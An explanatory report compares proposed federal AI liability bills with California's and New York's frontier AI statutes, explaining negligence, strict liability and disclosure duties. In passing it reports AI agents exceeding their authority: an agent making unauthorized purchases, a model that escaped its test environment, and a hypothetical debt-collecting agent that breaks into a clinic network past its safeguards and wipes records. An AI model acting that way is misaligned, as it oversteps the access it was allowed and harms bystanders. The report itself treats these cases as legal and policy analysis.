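# Federal AI liability bills compared with state frontier AI statutes

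## What are liability suits, disclosure laws and catastrophic AI risk?

American lawmakers have taken two main approaches to the harm that artificial intelligence might cause. The first is liability, which would let people injured by an AI system, or a public official, sue the company responsible and have a court make it pay. Members of Congress have proposed liability bills since 2023, but none has become law. The second approach, which several states have adopted, is disclosure. Their statutes require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can ask a court to fine those that do not comply. California enacted the first of these statutes, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. Illinois had joined them by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's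 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Most of the legal vocabulary on both sides is much older than computers, and an electric heater is enough to explain it.

### Suing after the harm

Suppose a woman buys a heater. One night it tips over, keeps running and sets the carpet alight, and the fire burns her arm and destroys her living room. She can sue the manufacturer under tort law, the body of law on wrongful injury. In the United States, tort law consists mostly of state rules that judges have developed case by case. As the plaintiff (the party who sues), she has the burden of proof and must show that her version is more likely true than not, a lower standard than a criminal prosecutor must meet.

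One argument open to her is negligence. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her loss. The usual fight is over how much care was reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand put the matter as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Say that a switch which cuts the power when the heater tips over costs $2, that one heater in 100,000 will start a fire without it, and that the average fire does $400,000 of damage. The switch then prevents an expected loss of $4 per heater, and a maker who omits it is negligent. If only one heater in 400,000 starts a fire, the expected loss falls to $1 and the omission is reasonable. Juries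 do not work with figures this neat, and most of them never hear of the formula. But it does bring out what a negligence suit needs, namely some evidence of how likely the accident was. Fire departments keep such records for heaters. Nobody has them for a kind of accident that has never happened.

She can also argue under product liability law that the heater itself was defective, regardless of how the manufacturer behaved. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own plans, for example if the factory wired the switch in her heater wrongly but the rest of the line is sound. A design defect affects every unit of the model, as when none has a switch although a safer design was practical. A warning defect is a flaw in the instructions, such as a box that said nothing about carpets.

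Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even without proof that it was careless. This applies in full to manufacturing defects, so excellent quality control is no defense. Liability for designs and warnings is closer to negligence, because most courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design or warning would have reduced the danger. Answering that involves much of the same weighing as Learned Hand's negligence test, which compares the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and severity of the harm it would prevent. Outside product law, strict liability also covers a few abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a demolition firm that uses explosives must pay for the neighbors' broken windows however carefully it set the charges.

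Whichever argument she chooses, the plaintiff has to prove causation: that the fire would not have happened but for the defect, and that it was a foreseeable enough result for the maker to be held liable. This is harder when someone else's act comes between the defect and the fire. If an arsonist had knocked the heater over on purpose, the manufacturer would argue that the arsonist caused the fire, and might well win. This matters for AI because several of the catastrophes lawmakers fear involve a malicious user.

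If she wins, the court awards her damages. Compensatory damages cover her medical bills, lost wages, pain and ruined furniture, and the court may add punitive damages if the maker was reckless. The prospect of paying damages also gives every heater maker a reason to fit the switch beforehand. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) therefore describes tort liability as a "stick" that both compensates and deters. Its "carrot" is immunity from suits in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure, a conditional protection that lawyers call a safe harbor.

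AI does not fit this scheme well. Haykel notes that American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service, and a plaintiff cannot claim a product defect without a product. The main federal liability bill would remove that obstacle by treating AI systems as products. Suits over partly automated cars have still gone slowly, even though a car is a physical product. Carmakers escaped liability in most of the cases Haykel surveys, but in August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot system.

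Haykel also describes a case in which negligence and strict liability could lead to different outcomes. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user on its own), spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases, but it failed. Haykel infers that AI agents can do harm even when nobody is grossly negligent. However, a plaintiff need only prove ordinary negligence, so the example does not quite establish that a careful developer would have escaped a suit. If OpenAI had taken all reasonable care, the reporter would recover the money under strict liability but not under negligence.

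The woman with the burned arm can sue under existing tort law. When a legislature creates a new duty, though, an injured person can usually sue over a breach only if the statute includes a private right of action. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026, includes one. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as a right for victims of sexually explicit forgeries to sue the people who make or spread them. A Californian injured by an AI model can still sue for negligence, but not for the developer's failure to publish a safety plan, because SB 53 leaves its penalties to the attorney general.

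### Duties before the harm

Suppose that a legislature requires every heater maker to publish a fire-safety plan and to report each fire within fifteen days. A maker that publishes no plan breaks this law on the day the plan is due, even if none of its heaters ever catches fire. In court, the attorney general has to prove that the maker failed to publish the plan, but doesn't have to identify a victim or prove causation or damages.

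The usual sanction for violating a disclosure law is a civil penalty, a fine that a court imposes at an official's request. It carries no prison term or criminal record. Unlike damages, which go to the injured person and rise with the loss, the penalty goes to the state, and statutes normally cap it. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, scaled to the severity of the offense.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and can punish a company that disobeys. An injunction against selling the heater would prevent fires instead of paying for them. Private plaintiffs, as well as officials, can sometimes obtain injunctions before harm occurs if they show that serious harm is close. The threat of damages is also meant to change what makers do in advance, but a tort claim for damages does not exist until somebody has suffered a loss.

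Duties that apply in advance vary in strength. A disclosure law lets the maker of a heater decide how safe it should be, as long as the public can read about the decision. A safety standard requires the heater to have a particular switch. An approval system keeps the heater out of shops until a government laboratory has tested it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, is roughly as strong as an approval system. It would make the most powerful AI developers submit their models for federal testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.

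Reasonable care, the central idea of negligence, can also be required in advance. In September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under this proposal, an official would apply the same standard that a jury would apply in a negligence suit, but before any harm occurred.

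Acting after a harm and acting before it both have drawbacks. A court that rules after a fire knows what went wrong, and careful makers bear little cost in the meantime, but the court can help only if the victim can trace the harm to a defendant who can pay. An official who acts beforehand can prevent a loss that no payment would repair, but has to know what to require, and the requirement burdens every maker it covers, including those whose heaters would never have hurt anyone.

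### Frontier models and the catastrophes at issue

The state statutes apply only to frontier models. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many different tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Computation used in later fine-tuning and modification counts toward the total.

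As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26. Only a company with a very large data center can train a model at that scale. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

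Catastrophic risk is the other term that fixes the reach of these laws, and here the details matter. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the elements of California's definition side by side, as if any one of them would do. In the statute they work together. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the harm must come about in one of the following ways:

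- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The fear is that a person with bad intentions and little training could get from a model the guidance that once took a specialist.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
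- The model evades the control of its developer or user. Researchers call this loss of control, and it is the only item on the list that need not involve any human wrongdoer or any recognizable crime.

A chatbot that gives one person lethal advice therefore falls outside the definition, even if the developer is clearly at fault, and so does a biased hiring program. Tort law has no such threshold, and an injury to one person is enough for a suit.

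No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe on this scale, but members of Congress now cite actual incidents when they argue for legislation. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In November, Representative Sara Jacobs of California spoke of models that escape their test environments and hack other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Both were promoting their own proposals, and such an escape counts as a catastrophe under California's definition only if it could lead to mass casualties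 or a billion-dollar loss. It does, however, make loss of control harder to dismiss as a purely theoretical risk.

### The measures and where they stand

The table begins with two 2023 proposals from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. One was a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most suits over what their users post. The other was an outline for a licensing system with a right to sue. Two of the later entries, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, are federal liability bills, and three are state measures, including California's vetoed SB 1047. The rest are federal proposals for duties that apply before any harm occurs. Among these, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, both from 2026, most resemble the state statutes because both call for safety frameworks and incident reports.

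The states have enacted more AI legislation than Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In Congress, Steptoe's tracker of August 3, 2026 listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on non-consensual sexual images. It listed the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act as introduced but not advanced further. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers will lapse when the present Congress ends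 on January 3, 2027.

| Measure | Date | Status | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Senate) | June 2023 | Lapsed January 2025 | Injured people; prosecutors |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (Senate) | September 2023 | Outline only; not enacted | A new oversight body; injured people |
| SB 1047 (California) | August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | California attorney general |
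| RISE Act (Senate) | June 2025 | Introduced | Nobody; it gives developers a defense in lawsuits |
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | September 2025 | Introduced | U.S. and state attorneys general; injured people |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | September 2025 | Introduced | Department of Energy |
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | California attorney general |
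| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Enacted | New York attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | July 23, 2026 | Introduced; no floor vote by September 17, 2026 | Department of Commerce |
| Duty-of-care proposal (Senate) | September 2026 | Under negotiation | Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | November 19, 2026 | Outline; bill still to come | Federal government |

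## What would the federal liability bills let people sue for?

The liability approach in Congress dates from June 2023, when Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online companies from suits over what their users post. It is doubtful that this protection covers a chatbot, which composes its own sentences, but a company could still argue that its chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote. The bill would have ended that argument for generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound on request. It would not have created a new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under some other law. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

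The framework that Hawley and Blumenthal published in September 2023 was broader and vaguer. It proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. It also called for AI companies to be liable to both that body and injured people when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. Blumenthal later made the case for private suits in a press release from Hawley's office for a bill on personal data and copyright, *Hawley Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*. He argued that consumers needed their own legal tools rather than "relying on government enforcement alone."

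Whether a new statute was needed depends partly on how well existing tort law works. In a statement to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues, the legal research group LawAI argued that existing law would work well in some respects. But it warned that courts decide one case at a time and may be slow, and that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

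The framework never became a bill, but Hawley later pursued its two halves separately. He worked with Blumenthal on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers testing models before release, and with Richard Durbin, Democrat of Illinois, on the AI LEAD Act, which covers lawsuits.

### Which systems and companies the AI LEAD Act covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a right to sue in federal court when one causes harm. Courts have usually classed software as a service, but they have begun to treat it as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a chatbot's alleged part in a minor's suicide, in which the court let a product liability claim proceed. The court held that the chatbot app could be a product and that the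 complaint concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. Other courts could still rule differently, but the Act would make AI systems products nationwide.

The bill defines an AI system very broadly, as any software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods." This includes spam filters and programs that rank loan applicants. The bill sets no threshold for training compute or revenue, so a two-person startup has the same duties as the largest frontier developer.

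A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, for their own use or for someone else's. Read literally, "owns" would make a person with a chess program a developer, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system. If a hospital licenses a model to draft discharge notes, the company that built the model is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that runs its own chatbot is both a developer and a deployer.

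The Act's definition of "design" was clearly written with AI in mind. It includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product." A language model picks up abilities in training that no engineer put there, and the definition prevents a developer from arguing, as it otherwise might, that such an ability was never part of the design. A design claim still depends on foreseeable risk, however, so someone hurt by a skill that nobody could have predicted would probably lose a design claim.

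### Four grounds for a suit

A plaintiff can win against a developer on any of four grounds. For each, she must meet the usual civil burden of proof and show, among other things, that the fault or defect was a "proximate cause" of her harm, meaning a sufficiently close and foreseeable one.

- **Negligent design:** the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- **Failure to warn:** the developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
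- **Breach of express warranty:** the developer made a material promise or factual statement about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
- **Strict liability:** the developer sold or distributed the system in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous, whether in normal use or in misuse that was reasonably foreseeable.

To win on negligent design, the plaintiff must prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that without it the system was not reasonably safe. Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed sixteen-year-old's suicidal thoughts over several weeks. His parents might show that a competitor's chatbot breaks off such conversations and gives the number of a crisis line, and that the defendant could have added the same feature cheaply. That case is fairly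 easy because the alternative is a filter around the model. If the problem lies in the training, the parents would have to show that different training would have produced a safer model, which few people outside the industry have the computers to test. The broad definition of design helps them a little, since it covers testing and fine-tuning, and they can argue that more of either was the reasonable alternative.

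The Act waives this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable," a phrase it does not define. The idea comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of product law that the American Law Institute published in 1998 and that courts often consult. It was meant for products such as exploding cigars, which are dangerous and nearly useless. A general chatbot that millions of people use for homework is a poor fit, but an app that only makes fake nude pictures of real people would be a better candidate. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the Act to a second source, a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council (an association of mostly conservative state legislators), with wording about development in place of the usual references to manufacturing.

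A court may infer that a system was defective without proof of a specific defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else. For example, if a new heater catches fire the first evening it is used, a jury can infer a defect without an engineer's testimony. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability defense lawyer at Reed Smith, doubted in December 2025 that this reasoning applies to AI. A large model's behavior depends on its training data, guardrails, operating environment and prompt, so it is hard to call any particular outcome ordinary. She also objected that the rule is more favorable to plaintiffs than the usual state version, which requires them to rule out other reasonable causes.

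The wording is less new than that suggests, since it follows the Restatement almost word for word. Lanphear's point about large models is good, but it may hurt plaintiffs more than developers, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. If she cannot establish what ordinarily happens, she loses the inference.

The strict liability ground is the most ambitious of the four and the least clear. A developer is liable for a defective system even if it "exercised all possible care," but the Act never defines a defective condition. Strict liability usually applies to manufacturing defects, which software rarely has because every copy is the same. The Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, as Lanphear observed, and puts all defects into a single category.

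That category must therefore include bad designs, but it is unclear whether a plaintiff who relies on it must still prove a safer alternative. The rule on alternatives applies to systems that are "unreasonably dangerous," a term from strict liability, but it cross-references the negligent design claim. A plaintiff would argue that strict liability lets her skip the alternative. The developer would reply that Congress can't have meant to let every plaintiff avoid the bill's main requirement. The plaintiff's reading would make the Act much tougher than the law most courts apply to heaters, while under the developer's reading, strict liability for designs would add little to negligence.

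The safer-design rule and the strict liability ground both concern the system as it was when it was sold or distributed. That works better for a heater, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, than for a commercial chatbot, which the developer usually keeps on its own servers and continues to change. A court could reasonably treat each new version as a new distribution, but that would not cover a model that was never put on the market. Some of the AI intrusions of 2026 began in test environments, with systems that their developers had not sold and perhaps had not distributed. The definition of a developer includes companies that build systems for their own use, but in such a case strict liability seems unavailable and a negligent design claim doubtful.

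To win a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must prove that when the system left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge at the time. An adequate warning is one that a reasonably prudent person would have given, in terms suited to an ordinary user. No warning is required for a danger that is open and obvious. However, the Act presumes that a risk is not open and obvious to users under eighteen. A company might persuade a court that any forty-year-old knows a chatbot is not a therapist, but if the user were fourteen, it would have to overcome that presumption.

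A warranty claim does not require carelessness. If a company advertises that its tutoring app cannot contact strangers, and the app puts a child in touch with one, the company is liable for harm caused by the broken promise.

Ordinary product law centers on bodily injury and damage to property other than the product itself. The Act adds financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, and the "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person." The $31.43 lost by the newspaper reporter whose agent bought unwanted eggs would count as a harm, but the reporter would still have to establish one of the four grounds to recover it. Lanphear asked how anyone would show a distortion of behavior, and what reputational injury means for an AI product. The Act does not define either term further.

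### Bystanders, companies and attorneys general

The Act's protection extends to bystanders. A claimant is any person who brings a liability action, and none of the four grounds requires the claimant to have used the system. Under strict liability, the Act explicitly makes the developer liable even if the claimant never bought the system from it and has no contract with it. If an AI dispatch system sends a delivery robot into a pedestrian, she can sue even though she is not a customer of any company involved. A man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted thief has suffered a harm the Act recognizes, even if he has never used the chatbot.

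Bystanders may still find it harder than customers to prove their claims. A pedestrian injured by a robot wouldn't have seen its manual, so in a warning case she has to show that a better warning to the robot's operator would have prevented her injury. She must also show that injury to someone in her position was foreseeable. If a malicious user harms someone with the system, the strict liability ground helps the victim to the extent that the misuse was foreseeable, but the developer may still dispute causation.

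The AI LEAD Act recognizes harm to companies but gives them no way to sue for it. The Act defines a "person" to include corporations, its findings mention harm to businesses, and the sections on developers and deployers both carry the heading "harm to business or consumer." Yet the section that creates the right to sue lists only the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The omission looks like a drafting slip, but it may be deliberate, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' section-by-section summary, gives the same list. In a catastrophe such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, hospitals, banks and utilities would bear much of the loss and would have to rely on state law.

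An attorney general could sue over the same attack, but mainly for individuals' damages, unless a court read the additional power to seek "other relief" broadly. Courts could also award injunctions and reasonable attorney fees. The fees matter for small claims because American plaintiffs normally pay their own lawyers, and few would do so for a $31.43 claim. Only the U.S. Attorney General could obtain civil penalties, and the Act sets no amount for them.

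Anyone who seeks an injunction must show a violation of the Act, and a developer violates the liability section only when its system has harmed somebody. A court could order a company to withdraw a chatbot after it caused a death, but an official who learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale could not use the Act to stop the release.

### When the deployer has to pay

A company that licenses an AI system and uses it as intended is not liable merely because it owns or uses the system. It becomes liable as a developer if it intentionally uses the system contrary to its intended use and that misuse causes the harm. If the developer has not specified an intended use, the court infers one from the target market and how the system is distributed.

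A deployer also becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, which means making a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot by following the developer's manual has not substantially modified it. The test is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But people routinely remove safeguards from open models, so if a user does this and harm follows, a plaintiff could argue that the developer must have anticipated the change. If that argument succeeds, the change was not a substantial modification under the Act, and the developer could still be strictly liable.

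A blameless deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would probably recover little from a bankrupt company. A court must dismiss the blameless deployer only if the developer is a party to the case and able to pay any likely judgment. The rule gives victims somebody to collect from and gives businesses a reason to check their AI suppliers' finances, but it could also ruin a blameless clinic whose supplier fails.

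Foreign suppliers raise the same problem, because an American court may have no power over them. Before making a system available in the United States, every foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive court papers under the Act. A developer without an agent could not lawfully deploy its system there, and the U.S. Attorney General could seek an injunction against the developer.

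The rule for cases where both parties are at fault seems to contradict itself. Each may be "jointly and severally liable," which ordinarily means that the victim can collect the full amount from either one. But the same sentence limits that liability to the share of the harm that the party's own conduct caused. If one defendant were bankrupt, a court would have to decide whether the victim could collect the full amount from the solvent one or only that defendant's share.

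### Contracts, deadlines and past harm

The Act bars terms of service that waive any right, rule out any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm that the Act covers. The same prohibition applies to contracts between developers and deployers. Many technology companies require users to take disputes to private arbitration and to give up class actions. These clauses rule out a forum or a procedure, so they appear to be unenforceable under the Act. Including a prohibited clause would itself be a violation that people could sue over, and for this violation an attorney general could sue before anyone is injured.

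Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This helps people harmed by AI, since someone whom an algorithm turned down for a job may not learn for years that an algorithm was involved. For children, the four years would not start until they turn eighteen, so someone injured at twelve could sue until twenty-two. The period would also be suspended for people whose mental illness or intellectual disability leaves them unable to make decisions about their legal rights. The Act sets no fixed number of years after release beyond which a developer can no longer be sued.

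It would also apply to any suit filed on or after the day of enactment, even if the conduct and the harm both came earlier. A developer could be strictly liable for a chatbot released in 2024, when most courts would have called it a service. Since *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court has presumed that statutes do not apply to past conduct unless Congress makes its intention clear. This clause makes that intention about as clear as possible. It would most help families whose children have already been harmed, but it would not add to deterrence, because developers cannot change past design decisions.

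### The objections and the sponsors' case

Lanphear's broader objection to the Act was that Congress has rarely legislated on product liability, which in the United States is a matter of state law. Uniform federal rules on its substance would, as far as she could tell, be unprecedented. A Senate filibuster blocked an attempt some forty years earlier. She also objected to the bill's opening findings, which state that several teenagers died after AI chatbots exploited them. When she wrote, no court had yet ruled on liability in those cases. She thought the bill unlikely to pass in its present form but expected the underlying question to persist. Courts were already moving toward treating software as a product, and the European Union had rewritten its product liability directive to include it.

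Durbin and Hawley had made their case before Lanphear published, and their materials respond to her points only indirectly. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car breaks and injures their child, and that AI should be no different. This is a good argument for a right to sue, but it doesn't help with Lanphear's harder question of how to recognize a defect in software. A chatbot that agrees too readily with an unhappy teenager may be working just as it was trained to, which makes a defect harder to identify than in a toy car whose wheel comes off.

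The sponsors also emphasized flexibility. According to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Act does not prescribe steps that a company must take, and the prospect of liability gives developers a reason to find safe designs themselves. Vered Horesh of the AI company Bria, who endorsed the bill, seems to have seen it differently, praising it for creating "clear, transparent standards for responsible development." The Act has few such standards. It requires reasonable care, and developers would learn what that means for language models as judges and juries decided cases. This leaves room for new designs but gives a careful company little guidance until the first verdicts.

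Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the Act, said that shielding social media platforms under Section 230 had been a critical mistake, and that the Act would keep AI companies from repeating it. But the Act does not mention Section 230, so a developer sued under the Act could still claim immunity, and a judge would have to decide whether it applies. Hawley's 2023 bill would have removed that defense.

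### What changed in the proposals of 2026

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The repeal would extend well beyond AI, to every site that hosts users' writing. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the draft, which is nearly 300 pages long, as combining AI rules with wider changes to internet liability and platform governance.

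The draft's liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, so anything unclear in that Act's standard is probably unclear here too. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) lists claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, for injuries that include financial, reputational and psychological harm. A plaintiff does not have to prove an alternative if the design is manifestly unreasonable. A deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses a system is liable as a developer, and contracts may not waive users' rights.

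Blackburn's draft also includes duties that do not depend on a victim suing. Chatbot developers would owe a duty of care, and a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The draft would create criminal offenses, with fines of up to $100,000 each, for chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage self-harm. Advanced AI developers that failed to take part in mandatory federal evaluations would face fines of at least $1 million per day. California's SB 53, by comparison, allows fines of at most $1 million per violation.

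By the fall, the subject of the debate had changed because AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Few participants opposed liability itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing law would work better than new rules.

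Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or on how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

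The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a bank when neither its developer nor its user meant it to, prosecutors may have no one whose intent they can prove. The bank could still sue for negligence in state court, as Paul Ohm of Georgetown University pointed out at a Senate hearing on September 30. Stanciuc therefore quotes a warning that is too broad as a description of all current law. In it, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm describes the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but agrees that the need to prove intent could limit hacking prosecutions.

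Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, aimed their AI Agent Accountability Act at this gap. Hawley argued at the same hearing that agents are "a product," and that whoever makes one recklessly should be held responsible if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. The most detailed account of the bill's terms, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), from Taiwan, describes separate tests for developers and operators. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to install reasonable safeguards against it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

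For developers, the standard is essentially negligence. Stanciuc described it similarly, as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. But Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for "reckless design." Recklessness means that a developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, while negligence can include simply failing to notice the risk. Negligence is the more likely reading, because Roll Call's story appeared while the legislation was still forthcoming and later accounts are more specific. Negligence would be a severe standard for a criminal offense, since criminal law seldom sends people to prison for carelessness alone.

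The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the bill would amend, already lets anyone who suffers damage or loss sue the violator, and companies regularly do. But it expressly bars such suits over the negligent design of software. Congress would have to lift or narrow that exclusion before the victim of a carelessly designed agent could sue its developer under that statute. If Congress did so, the bank would gain a federal claim that the AI LEAD Act would deny it.

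It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had. But a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced."

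Ohm would have gone further than Hawley and Murphy, at least for the worst injuries. At the hearing, he proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking statute.

A week later, on October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of a bill built on a similar idea. It is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to her press release at Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It uses a strict liability standard, under which developers would be responsible for harm "even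 if they took reasonable care," in Stanciuc's description.

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to collect debts. The agent, on its own initiative, breaks into a clinic's network and wipes the medication records, and a patient dies after a nurse gives her the wrong dose. The agent got around the developer's safeguards, which were the best available. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer would probably not be liable, because its safeguards were reasonable. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient's family could sue even though she was a bystander, but they would have to prove a defect, and the developer would argue that no safer design existed. Under the CLAIM Act, as Stanciuc describes it, the developer's care would be no defense. The family would still have to show that the agent's intrusion caused the death, and the developer would probably blame the nurse.

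## What did California's vetoed SB 1047 require?

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, California's SB 1047 would have given officials a way to stop the release of a dangerous model before it hurt somebody. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. Like the later state statutes, it would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It also would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, so a developer that published everything on time could still have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

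### Covered models and critical harms

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that this was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup that raised enough money to train such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

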